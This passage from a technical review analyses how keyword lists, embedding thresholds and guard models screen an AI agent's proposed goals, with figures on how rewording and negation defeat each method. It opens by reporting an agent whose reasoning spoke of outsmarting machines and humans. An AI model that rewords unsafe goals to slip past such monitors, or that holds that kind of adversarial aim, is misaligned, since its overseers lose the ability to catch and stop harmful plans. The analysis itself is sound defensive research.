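The same paper reports output that no list of modules could catch. While planning a puzzle, a version of the system built on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say they saw several such cases. The sentence may be mostly an exaggerated echo of the prompt's request for a hard puzzle to test somebody's intelligence. Either way, it appeared in the model's reasoning, and the module check covers only the program,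 which can contain nothing but harmless arithmetic even if the puzzle was written for a disturbing reason.

### Meaning without the listed words

Nobody seems to have measured how often keyword lists miss an agent's reworded goals. The closest evidence comes from online platforms, where people have long posted banned content without using the banned words.

Text that a keyword filter misses often wasn't written to avoid it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tried using keywords to select posts about conflicts over AI. Of 382 posts sampled by hand from polarized communities, a strict rule kept 113 (29.6%) and a looser one kept 156 (40.8%). Much of the conflict was in images, titles, implicit references or the forum where the post appeared. The study dropped the keywords and took every post from its chosen forums instead. An agent's goals can depend on context in the same way. "Go ahead with the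 cleanup from yesterday's notes" contains no suspicious word, and whether it is dangerous depends on what the notes say.

The most detailed measurements are from Twitch, a live-streaming site whose AutoMod tool screens chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets on private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation, it caught 6% and 7%. Of the hateful messages it missed, 89.8% contained no profanity.

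These figures alone don't prove that AutoMod responds to particular words, since messages with slurs might also be more hateful in other ways. So Shukla and colleagues took 110 messages that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages were already hateful, so it blocked them because of the change in wording.

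Twitch describes AutoMod as a machine-learning system, although Shukla and colleagues infer that a blocklist removes some messages before that system processes them. The audit therefore doesn't measure a pure keyword list, but it does show that a more elaborate filter can behave like one. AutoMod also evaluated each message separately, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones came between them. It would presumably miss a plan that an agent spreads over several innocent-looking goals.

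Other moderation services have similar problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All five let through too much implicit hate, and they often treated group names, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

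When people do try to avoid a list, the list changes how they write. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the process as self-compounding. A platform bans particular terms, users coin replacements, and some of the meaning moves into images and sound, which a text filter can't read. The vocabulary of such groups also changes quickly for reasons unrelated to bans, so a list that was complete last year may have gaps now.

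The need to be understood, however, limits how far writers can reword a message. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) explains this limit with a theory that treats conversation as joint work between people with shared background knowledge. As a wording moves further from the usual one, it becomes harder for software to recognize but also harder for readers to understand. A close-knit group can go further than a writer who wants a wide audience, because its members can fill in more from what they already know.

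Fillies and colleagues made 700 altered versions of 20 false statements about COVID-19 and asked seven language models whether each contained misinformation. In 42 of 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, detection fell steadily as the amount of change increased. GPT-4o-mini misclassified half the statements when between four and five important words in a sentence of 10 to 15 words were paraphrased. The sample is small, and the detectors were language models, which should cope with unfamiliar wording much better than a fixed list.

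That limit probably constrains an agent less than it constrains people. Usually the only reader of a self-proposed goal is the same model in the same surroundings, so writer and reader share nearly all their background. An agent that wipes its message history between runs, like the one Nachkov and colleagues built, has slightly more reason to write plainly, because the next run has only the saved files to go on. But an agent would not need coded language for most goals. People coin new terms when the usual ones are blocked and no ordinary word will do. English already has dozens of ordinary ways to say that files should be deleted, and a model may pick any of them without trying to hide anything.

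### Harmless text that lists block

Adding terms to a list can prevent some misses, but it also blocks more harmless text, partly because lists are compiled carelessly. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gathers published lists of hateful words and finds ordinary words in them, including the names of countries such as India. The paper removes these words before using the lists to find related terms, because they would have brought in the names of other countries.

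Even a carefully compiled list can block harmless text, because people also use the listed words for good purposes. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering context, so Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, some of them educational, using 20 such terms. AutoMod, which had missed almost four-fifths of the hateful messages, blocked 89.5% of these harmless sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

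Across the four datasets, which included deliberately difficult examples, AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of the harmless messages. At those rates, the earlier mix of 20 bad items in 1,000 would produce about four catches and 157 false alarms. Ordinary chat is easier than the test data, so the real number of false alarms is probably lower. A computer workspace may be harder, because harmless goals there are full of alarming verbs, as when an agent needs to kill a frozen process, drop duplicate rows or delete a temporary file.

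False alarms are also more common for some groups than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers, all of the kind developers use to clean training data, on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. One list, of sexual vocabulary, was used in cleaning the C4 training set. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other list, of slurs, flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7% for cisgender people) because it lacks vocabulary associated with transgender people. A list's errors therefore depend heavily on which words it includes.

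Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests that a filter match is weak evidence of harm, although the figure isn't the usual false-alarm rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also compared the sexual-vocabulary list with three guard models, which are classifiers built to check language models. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.25 for one guard model and about 0.5 for the other two. A guard model added to a word list may therefore repeat some of the list's mistakes.

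Negation also causes false alarms, as with G4 in the archive example. HateCheck, a set of tests by Röttger and colleagues, examines hate-speech detectors one function at a time, including whether they can tell a hateful statement from its denial or from a reply that quotes it to object. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's Perspective tool had fewer problems on these tests than freely available models, but still had trouble with negation, replies that oppose hate, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. An agent's safety rules are mostly negative statements about dangerous acts, so a screen that responds to the name of the act will keep rejecting goals such as "Check that no script deletes the archive".

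### Anticipating every violation

In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a design for AI agents, Cao, Chang and colleagues at Snap (2026) criticize systems that let an agent produce an action freely and then check it with regular expressions, keyword lists or classifiers. They argue that such a check has to anticipate and list every possible violation, which becomes combinatorially harder as the agent's range of actions grows more complex.

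The results of Stranisci and colleagues lend this some support. The three guard models each returned between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe verdicts on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Many concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters were not designed to detect. Guard models make mistakes too, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what these models flagged in the smaller sample, but a list still cannot catch a kind of harm that its compilers never considered.

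Cao and colleagues propose to rule out unsafe actions before the agent produces them. The designer writes conditions that every safe action must meet. If C is the set of actions that meet them all, and π(a) is the probability that the agent would otherwise choose action a, the agent instead chooses with probability

π_safe(a) = π(a) / π(C) if a is in C, and 0 if it is not,

where π(C) is the total probability of all the actions in C. Unsafe actions become impossible, and safe ones keep their relative chances.

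When applied to the wording of goals, this method still requires someone to anticipate rewordings. Suppose a proposer would write G0 with probability 0.6, G1 with probability 0.3 and G5 with probability 0.1, and the only condition is that a goal must not contain "delete". G0's probability drops to zero and the other two add up to 0.4, so the probability of G1, the rewording, rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of G5 to 0.25. An ordinary keyword list that rejects G0 and asks for a new goal until one passes would give the same probabilities. The method avoids the wasted attempts and ensures that a forbidden action never reaches a check, but somebody still has to write a condition that separates G1 from G5, which a list of words can't express.

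The approach suits database commands, the example Cao and colleagues use. A database accepts only commands in a fixed language, so a designer can state exactly which of them are read-only. For the same reason, lists work well wherever each thing has a small, known set of names, as Python modules, file paths and account numbers do. For example, an order to pay a forbidden account must include the account's number, however the agent describes the payment.

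Even a closed vocabulary can contain aliases. A list of protected paths would have missed the pointer folders in the TechRadar story unless the filter first resolved each one to its target. That step is mechanical, unlike working out everything that "stale archive material" might refer to. If the agent needs only a small set of actions, it can be safer still to list those and reject everything else.

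Lists also have practical advantages. A computer can check a sentence against thousands of entries in a tiny fraction of a second. The same goal always gets the same verdict, and the screen can report which entry caused a rejection. Anybody can also read the list and look for gaps. Zhao and colleagues name shutil, a module that can copy and delete whole folders, among the packages they restrict, but it is missing from their printed list. A reader can notice this and ask which version the system used, whereas a similar gap in a classifier might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

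For goals in plain sentences, the most dependable use of a list is to store each rejected goal and block exact repeats. This is useful because an agent with poor records, like that of Nachkov and colleagues, may well propose the same goal again. An operator can also let words such as "delete" trigger a closer review instead of a rejection. G4 would then go ahead after that review, but G1 would skip it because it matches no entry.

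## Embedding-similarity thresholds

A word-overlap filter misses G1, "Clear out stale archive material so there is more room", because G1 shares no words with G0. An embedding model can still place the two close together, since both are about getting rid of old files to make room.

### From text to verdict

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers for each token and adjusts it according to the surrounding tokens, so "free" in "free disk space" ends up with different numbers from "free" in "free of charge". It then averages the lists, or keeps only the last one, to get a single list for the whole text, called the embedding. The embedding is a vector, so we can treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Large current models use between about 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions.

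Developers usually train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two versions of one sentence. Training adjusts the model until each text lies closer to its partner than to other texts in the training data.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (|a| |b|),

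where d is the number of dimensions and |a| is the length of a. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0.

Let B be the set of stored bad goals, e(x) the embedding of a text x, and τ the threshold. The screen rejects a new goal g if

max cos(e(g), e(b)) ≥ τ, taken over all b in B.

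In the archive example, B contains only G0. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration, but a real model would probably rank the goals in much the same order.

| Goal | Similarity to G0 (illustrative) | Verdict at τ = 0.80 | Verdict at τ = 0.70 | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: clear out stale archive material | 0.72 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| G2: halve the archive | 0.68 | Accept | Accept | Depends on the means |
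| G3: list the files and their sizes | 0.76 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| G4: never delete the files | 0.94 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| G5: compress the files | 0.90 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

At a threshold of 0.80, the screen misses the rewording (G1) and blocks the prohibition and the honest revision (G4 and G5). Lowering the threshold to 0.70 catches G1 but also blocks G3. Any threshold that blocks G1 also blocks G3, G4 and G5, because all three are closer to G0 than G1 is. This is still better than word overlap, where a cutoff low enough to reject G1 rejected everything. An unrelated goal such as "Reply to the unread messages" might score 0.2 here and would pass at either threshold.

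False alarms also become more common as the store grows. The screen uses the highest similarity to any stored goal, and adding a goal can raise that maximum but never lower it. If a harmless goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold against each entry, and the entries are independent (an unrealistic assumption), a store of 500 entries has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, chance of blocking it. An operator who adds every rejected goal to the store therefore has to keep checking the threshold.

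### Same topic, different act

G4 scores high because it is about the same files, disk and act as G0, and differs only in forbidding the act. Embeddings tend to register a shared topic much more strongly than a "not", a changed number or a change in who does what to whom. Training probably encourages this. The model has to pick out the text paired with a sentence from other texts that are mostly about unrelated topics, so recognizing the topic is nearly always enough.

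*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) tested embedding similarity while looking for a way to merge duplicate facts that a search agent had collected. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write matching and non-matching pairs of short facts in 19 scenarios and compared them using E5-base, a small embedding model. Facts with the same meaning consistently scored above 0.95. So did many pairs in which one fact negated the other, the two differed slightly in a date or quantity, or one called a person a company's investor and the other called someone its CEO. The study gives no rates for these errors. E5 models often score even unrelated texts around 0.7, so a threshold of 0.95 is less strict than it looks. But raising it would not have helped, because many non-matching pairs scored in the same range as the matching ones.

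The revised method keeps the 0.95 similarity threshold as a first pass, then applies fixed rules. Two facts count as the same only if both or neither are negated, any numbers match exactly, and their relations are similar enough in a separate comparison. The program also compares the facts with subject and object swapped, so it can match "A founded B" with "B was founded by A".

These rules would correctly separate G4 from G0. In a screen, they would also wrongly separate G0 from "Do not keep the old project files", which asks for the same deletion but contains a negation. Rules this strict are better for sending a pair for closer review than for clearing it.

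An embedding can encode negation even if the negation barely changes its cosine similarity to other embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed images and captions in one space, and subtracted the vector for a phrase such as "a dog" from the vector for "not a dog". The difference was 31% as long as a whole embedding, and it pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Yet if two vectors have length 1 and differ by a vector of length 0.31, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, which is only 0.05 lower than for identical vectors. Text-only models may behave differently, but the arithmetic applies to any embedding.

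Training might therefore fix this problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), which calls it negation blindness, proposes adding a component to existing models to make them more sensitive to negation. One of its test cases compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. A useful model has to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation is. Likewise, a useful screen has to place G1 closer to G0 than G4 is.

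Changes in who does what are harder to catch than changes in what a text mentions. In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) started from databases that store knowledge as linked entities, such as a drug, its effect and the symptom it affects. They removed or replaced an entity or a link, for example changing "increases" to "decreases", and had a language model write both the original and altered versions as prose. They then tested how well word-overlap scores, embeddings and language-model judges could tell whether two passages had the same content, choosing each score's threshold on separate validation data.

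No method was best throughout, and many did worse when a link had changed than when an entity had changed. The strongest language-model judges matched or beat the older methods on changed links. On removed entities, Sentence-T5, an embedding model, beat most of the judges, but it did much worse on ecological data than on general knowledge. The judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the comparison probably understates what current judges can do.

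In these terms, the files are the entities and the action is the link. An embedding screen should be fairly good at detecting that a goal concerns the print queue instead of the archive, but worse at detecting that the agent now plans to compress the archive instead of deleting it. For an honest revision, the change in action is usually the difference that matters.

### Many things in one vector

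A single vector also has limited room. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a search system needs if some query must be able to return any possible set of k documents out of n. They required every document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, and proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

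d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof is a packing argument. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, or one of them would rank some document wrongly. So balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them fit.

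If a screen stores 100 goals and a new goal may match any two of them, there are C(100, 2) = 4,950 possible pairs. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives 8.51/2.40, so the embedding needs at least four dimensions. Even when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions. Current models have thousands. For a million documents, where a query may match any 1,000, the bound rises to 3,296, which is a problem for web search but hardly for a list of one agent's rejected goals.

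Their experiment is more worrying for a filter. It used 50,000 short profiles listing things a person likes, and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20% of the right answers in their first 100 results. In a small version with 46 profiles, the best model put fewer than 60% of the right answers in its first two results, although 12 dimensions were enough in principle to get them all right. Training a model on similar examples hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and the 46 profiles at once.

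Checking a plan with dozens of steps for one forbidden step is like asking the question about a profile with dozens of likes. If step 17 deletes the archive and the other steps tidy file names, the plan's vector will mostly reflect the tidying. Embedding parts of a text separately can help. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia's language models, describes a filter for training data that cuts each text into overlapping windows of 512 bytes (80 or 90 English words) and uses the highest similarity between any two windows. Each step of an agent's plan could be a window, but cutting a text can remove context that makes a phrase harmless. For example, a filter could flag "delete the archive" if a cut separated it from "Check that no script will".

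Another remedy is to keep several vectors for each text, typically one per token. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs relevance patterns for which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the size of the pattern, and therefore argues for using several vectors. In the experiment with the profiles, a multi-vector model did much better than the single-vector models but was still far from solving the task.

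### Rephrased exam questions

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of word matching, embeddings and a language model on reworded text. It compares how well they find reworded test questions in a model's training data. Developers try to remove these questions because a model that has seen them gets a misleadingly high score. The task is much like screening goals, where the test questions correspond to stored bad goals and the training texts to new proposals.

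Yang and colleagues first showed that training a model on reworded test questions can raise its score on the originals. They had a language model rephrase the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the rephrased questions. Its score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4, then the leading model.

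They then tested the detection methods on abstract algebra, sociology and US history, using 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs for each subject. The word-matching method flagged a pair if the two texts shared ten consecutive words, a 10-gram. For embeddings they used two small models with a threshold of 0.5. The language-model method, which they call the LLM decontaminator, asked a model such as GPT-4 whether one text was a rephrasing of the other. These are the F1 scores for questions rephrased in English and for questions translated into Chinese:

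| Method | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | History, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | History, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, Multi-QA model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Language model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

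Random guessing scores 0.5. The rephrasing procedure may partly explain the 10-gram method's zeros. It checks each new version with a detector and tries again if the detector fires, and Yang and colleagues give n-gram overlap as their example of a detector. If they used it here, the procedure had already discarded every version that the method could catch. In that case, the zeros show that such rewordings exist, but not how common they are. The method also can't catch goals shorter than ten words, such as the nine-word G0, because even an exact copy contains no run of ten.

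On algebra and sociology in English, the better embedding model beat the language model. But the multilingual model scored only 0.111 on history in English, which means it caught about six of the 100 rephrased questions. The same model scored 0.985 on the history questions in Chinese, so the subject can't be the whole explanation, though Yang and colleagues describe the low score as trouble with the subject. The language model, by contrast, never did badly. It raised no false alarms on these pairs, so its English scores imply it missed about 6 to 11 of every 100 rephrasings.

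Results for computer code were similar. On programming problems rewritten in the same language, Python, the two embedding models scored 0.903 and 0.938, and the language model scored 0.995. On problems translated into C, the embedding models' scores fell to 0.438 and 0.774, while the language model scored 0.974.

All these scores probably overstate how well an embedding threshold would screen goals, because random pairs of exam questions are easy to tell apart. The test contained no deliberate near misses, such as a question and its negation, the kind of pair that produced the false matches in the study of E5. A test on goals would need harmless near misses like G4 and G5 among its negative examples.

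Yang and colleagues also searched real training data. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote by the Self-Instruct method, they found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Presumably the model restated familiar tasks by itself, without anyone trying to hide them from a filter.

### Later tests with stronger embeddings

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on a larger scale with an eight-billion-parameter embedding model that then ranked second on a leading benchmark for such models. They compared two sets of programming problems, MBPP and CodeForces, with the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. For each problem, they retrieved the most similar training texts and had Gemini models decide which were semantic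 duplicates, meaning that learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

They found duplicates for every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems, then ran standard filters on the confirmed duplicates. The most effective filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. One of them, an embedding-similarity cutoff of 0.8 with an older model for code, caught 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

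Embedding thresholds would perform better on reworded goals than they did in this test. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, so many of the easy duplicates were probably gone. The test also defined duplicates broadly. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems described different situations and shared only an algorithm. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs. The count also omits any duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues' own model placed far from the original, because they found the pairs by embedding search.

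Spiesberger and colleagues' comparison of cosine similarity with true duplication is more useful for setting a threshold. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8, so 15% to 40% of even the closest pairs were different tasks. When the researchers wrote duplicates themselves, cosine similarity generally separated duplicates from other pairs better than word-overlap scores did.

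A training experiment confirmed that texts with similar embeddings don't necessarily contain the same task. MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, had no duplicates in the Olmo data, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the texts closest to it by cosine similarity. Accuracy changed little, from 66.0% to 68.6% with texts from one source and to 65.3% with texts from another. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy to about 86% or more, even on the other half.

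Weller and colleagues tested rewording more directly, by replacing the items in their 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 38.9%. Embeddings cope better with synonyms than keywords do, but a loss of more than a third from synonyms alone is still large.

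### Choosing a threshold

Researchers usually choose a threshold using pairs of texts that people have labeled as matching or not. They compute each pair's similarity, try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the best F1. The chosen threshold varies between studies. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose 0.75 in *Say It Another Way* to check that reworded prompts kept their meaning, after finding that thresholds on ROUGE-L made little difference. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) chose 0.825 in *SPARTA*, using a newer model and 310 labeled pairs.

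| Source | Embedding model | Threshold | Texts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Multi-QA MiniLM | 0.5 | Exam questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Multi-QA MiniLM | 0.6 | Programming problems |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeLlama | 0.9 | Programming problems |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.5 to 0.6 | Programming problems |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Sentence-BERT | 0.75 | Reworded test prompts |
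| Zinkovich and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.825 | Reworded questions about images |
| *Dense Process Supervision* | E5-base | 0.95 | Short facts |

Much of the spread comes from the embedding models, since each has its own typical range of scores. An operator who changes the model therefore has to set the threshold again. Scores also depend on the texts being compared. In *From Small to Large* (2026), language models tried to reconstruct medical exam questions. Reconstructions that a judge marked as correct had an average similarity of 0.571 to the original, and those it marked as wrong averaged 0.431. A threshold of 0.75 would probably have rejected most of both groups.

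Even one model on one test may need several thresholds. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions within each MMLU subject and found that algebra questions resemble one another much more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 suits algebra but makes rephrased sociology questions hard to spot, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes the same difficulty with texts on computer security, which score high against each other by default because they share so much vocabulary. An agent that looks after one archive presents a similar problem, because nearly all its goals, good and bad, will mention files, folders and disk space.

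The best F1 is also the wrong target for a screen whose misses cost more than its false alarms. Suppose a miss costs C_m, a false alarm costs C_f, and a pair with similarity s has probability p(s) of stating the same goal. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when p(s) C_m > (1 − p(s)) C_f, that is, when

p(s) > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If losing the archive is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless goal, the screen should reject any goal with more than a 5% probability of causing that loss. On the curve that Spiesberger and colleagues measured, a 5% probability likely corresponds to a similarity near 0.4, well below the 0.5 to 0.6 they suggest as a practical threshold. For goals close to that cutoff, about 19 rejections in 20 would be false alarms. Few operators would tolerate that for long, but the calculation assumes that the screen can only accept or reject a goal.

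### A shortlist for a judge

Defenders of embeddings can fairly argue that most of these errors come from using a similarity score to make the final decision. The score works much better as a first pass that selects which stored goals to compare with the new one. A language model then judges each pair, though it also makes mistakes. Even Weller and colleagues, who criticize embeddings, consider them useful for this first stage.

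Yang and colleagues built their decontaminator this way. For each test question, the program retrieves the k most similar training texts, and a language model answers true or false for each. Comparing a goal with 10,000 stored ones by cosine takes a fraction of a second, while 10,000 calls to a language model would be slow and expensive. A high similarity score for G4 or G5 does no harm in a shortlist, because the language model can take the "never" or the "compress" into account and let the goal through.

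However, the judge can only recognize a match that is in the shortlist. The system's catch rate is therefore the shortlist's retrieval rate multiplied by the judge's recognition rate on the retrieved matches. If the shortlist contains the right stored goal 90% of the time and the judge recognizes 95% of those matches, the system catches 85.5% of rewordings. A better judge could raise that to 90% at most.

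The number of matches checked affects how many duplicates are found. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match, and for 75.9% when they checked the closest 100. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match (k = 1) in some of their searches, so they probably undercounted duplicates. For MBPP, whose problems are simpler, the closest match was a duplicate about 90% of the time. Simple goals may behave more like MBPP problems, but nobody seems to have measured this.

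The Nemotron report's filter, an example of current practice, retrieves the 20 best candidates by a combined score, plus the top two by each separate measure, including shared runs of words. It then calls the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, only if a pair has a similarity of at least 0.75 or enough text in common. This saves money but brings back the threshold. With the illustrative scores above, G0 would be the closest stored goal to G1, but at 0.72 the pair would not reach the judge. A screen is safer if it sends the top few candidates to the judge whatever their scores, or at least sets the threshold very low.

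Zinkovich and colleagues instead used similarity to check pairs that a judge had approved as paraphrases. Together with a rule on punctuation and capital letters, the 0.825 threshold raised the judge's precision from 0.530 to 0.671 but lowered its recall from 0.946 to 0.847. That suited their goal of collecting valid paraphrases, but in a screen it would discard some of the rewordings that the judge had correctly caught.

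Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing the threshold with a small model trained to decide whether two texts are duplicates. They trained two such classifiers on the judge's labels. In a held-out set, the MBPP classifier caught 89% of the duplicates and the CodeForces classifier caught 84%. About 97% of the pairs that each flagged were duplicates according to the judge. Such a classifier reads both texts together, as a judge does, but costs less to run.

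An agent with a short history may not need a shortlist. Two hundred rejected goals of ten words each come to 2,000 words, which a current language model can easily read along with the new goal. A shortlist becomes worthwhile when the store grows to many thousands of goals, for instance because many agents share it. At any size, it helps only when the new goal resembles one already in the store. The first time an agent proposes to publish the payroll, the closest entries may all be about deleting files, and the judge will need more than a list of past rejections.

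## Classifiers and language-model judges

A screen can assess a goal unlike any it has rejected before by using a guard model or a judge. A guard model's developer trains it on thousands of texts to reproduce the safe or unsafe labels that people or other models gave them. The guard model then gives each new goal a score between 0 and 1, and the screen rejects the goal if the score is on the unsafe side of a threshold, usually 0.5. A judge instead assesses the goal against the operator's written rules.

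The difference between guard models and judges matters most when the rules change. An operator can change a judge's verdict on the next goal by adding "Never remove the only copy of a file" to its instructions, whereas a guard model usually needs new training. A judge can also take a description of the workspace as input and output a reason for a rejection. Guard models are usually smaller, so they cost less to run. The two categories overlap, because many guard models are small language models with extra training, and a program can turn a judge's answer into a score by reading the probability it assigned to "yes".

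Either kind of model should interpret G1, "Clear out stale archive material so there is more room", as removing files, but it could still give G0 and G1 different verdicts.

### Label flips in six guard models

The fullest measurement of this problem is in *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested a large and a small version of each of three open guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model estimated the probability that a text was safe, and a probability of 0.5 or more counted as "safe".

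The texts were answers that a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. The same model then rephrased each answer, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and checked its own work, discarding any version that it thought had changed the meaning. A label flip occurs when a paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original. The label-flip rate is

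LFR = (original texts with at least one flipped paraphrase) / (all original texts).

Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for texts that first scored as confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), confidently safe (0.75 to 1) or in between.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Between | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
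| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The "confidently unsafe" column matters most for a screen, because it corresponds to a goal that was firmly rejected and then reworded. Between 36% and 75% of confidently unsafe texts had at least one paraphrase that the same model accepted. The corresponding figure for confidently safe texts was always below 1%.

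The texts were a chat model's answers, many of them opinions or refusals, and none was a plan that somebody was about to carry out, so these rates shouldn't be read as miss rates for an agent's goals. The rate also depends on how many paraphrases each text has, because a single flip counts against the whole set. If each paraphrase flips with probability p, independently of the others, a set of n contains at least one flip with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A label-flip rate of 50% then corresponds to a 13% chance per paraphrase in sets of five, but only 7% in sets of ten. The published rate is therefore closer to the risk from an agent that gets several tries than to the risk from a single rewording.

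The percentages for unsafe texts probably also come from very few cases. Pinneri and Louizos don't state how many texts fell into each band, but the percentages give some indication. The confidently safe band for the large Granite Guardian must have held more than 1,500 texts, because a rate of 0.06% isn't possible with fewer. The rates for unsafe texts look like small fractions: 35.71% is 5/14, 53.12% is 17/32, and 60% could be as few as 3 out of 5. The true counts may be multiples of these, but if the first was 5 of 14, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

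This imbalance may explain part of the contrast between safe and unsafe texts. Scores are noisy, so if nearly all the texts are harmless, many of the few scored as unsafe are false alarms caused by unlucky wording. Almost any paraphrase will correct these by returning them to "safe". The label-flip rate doesn't take into account which texts really were unsafe, so it counts these corrections together with real misses.

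Some of the paraphrases also changed the original meaning. To check the filter that screened them, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs it classified as equivalent, 64% had a rating of 4 or more, and it found 57% of all pairs with such a rating. Precision passed 90% only when they kept just the filter's most confident matches, which excluded nearly all the real ones, or when they accepted a looser standard of similarity. The filter probably did better on the actual data, where most candidates were generated by a model as paraphrases. Still, one of the printed examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the second instruction lets some people in, so it is reasonable for a guard model to score the two differently.

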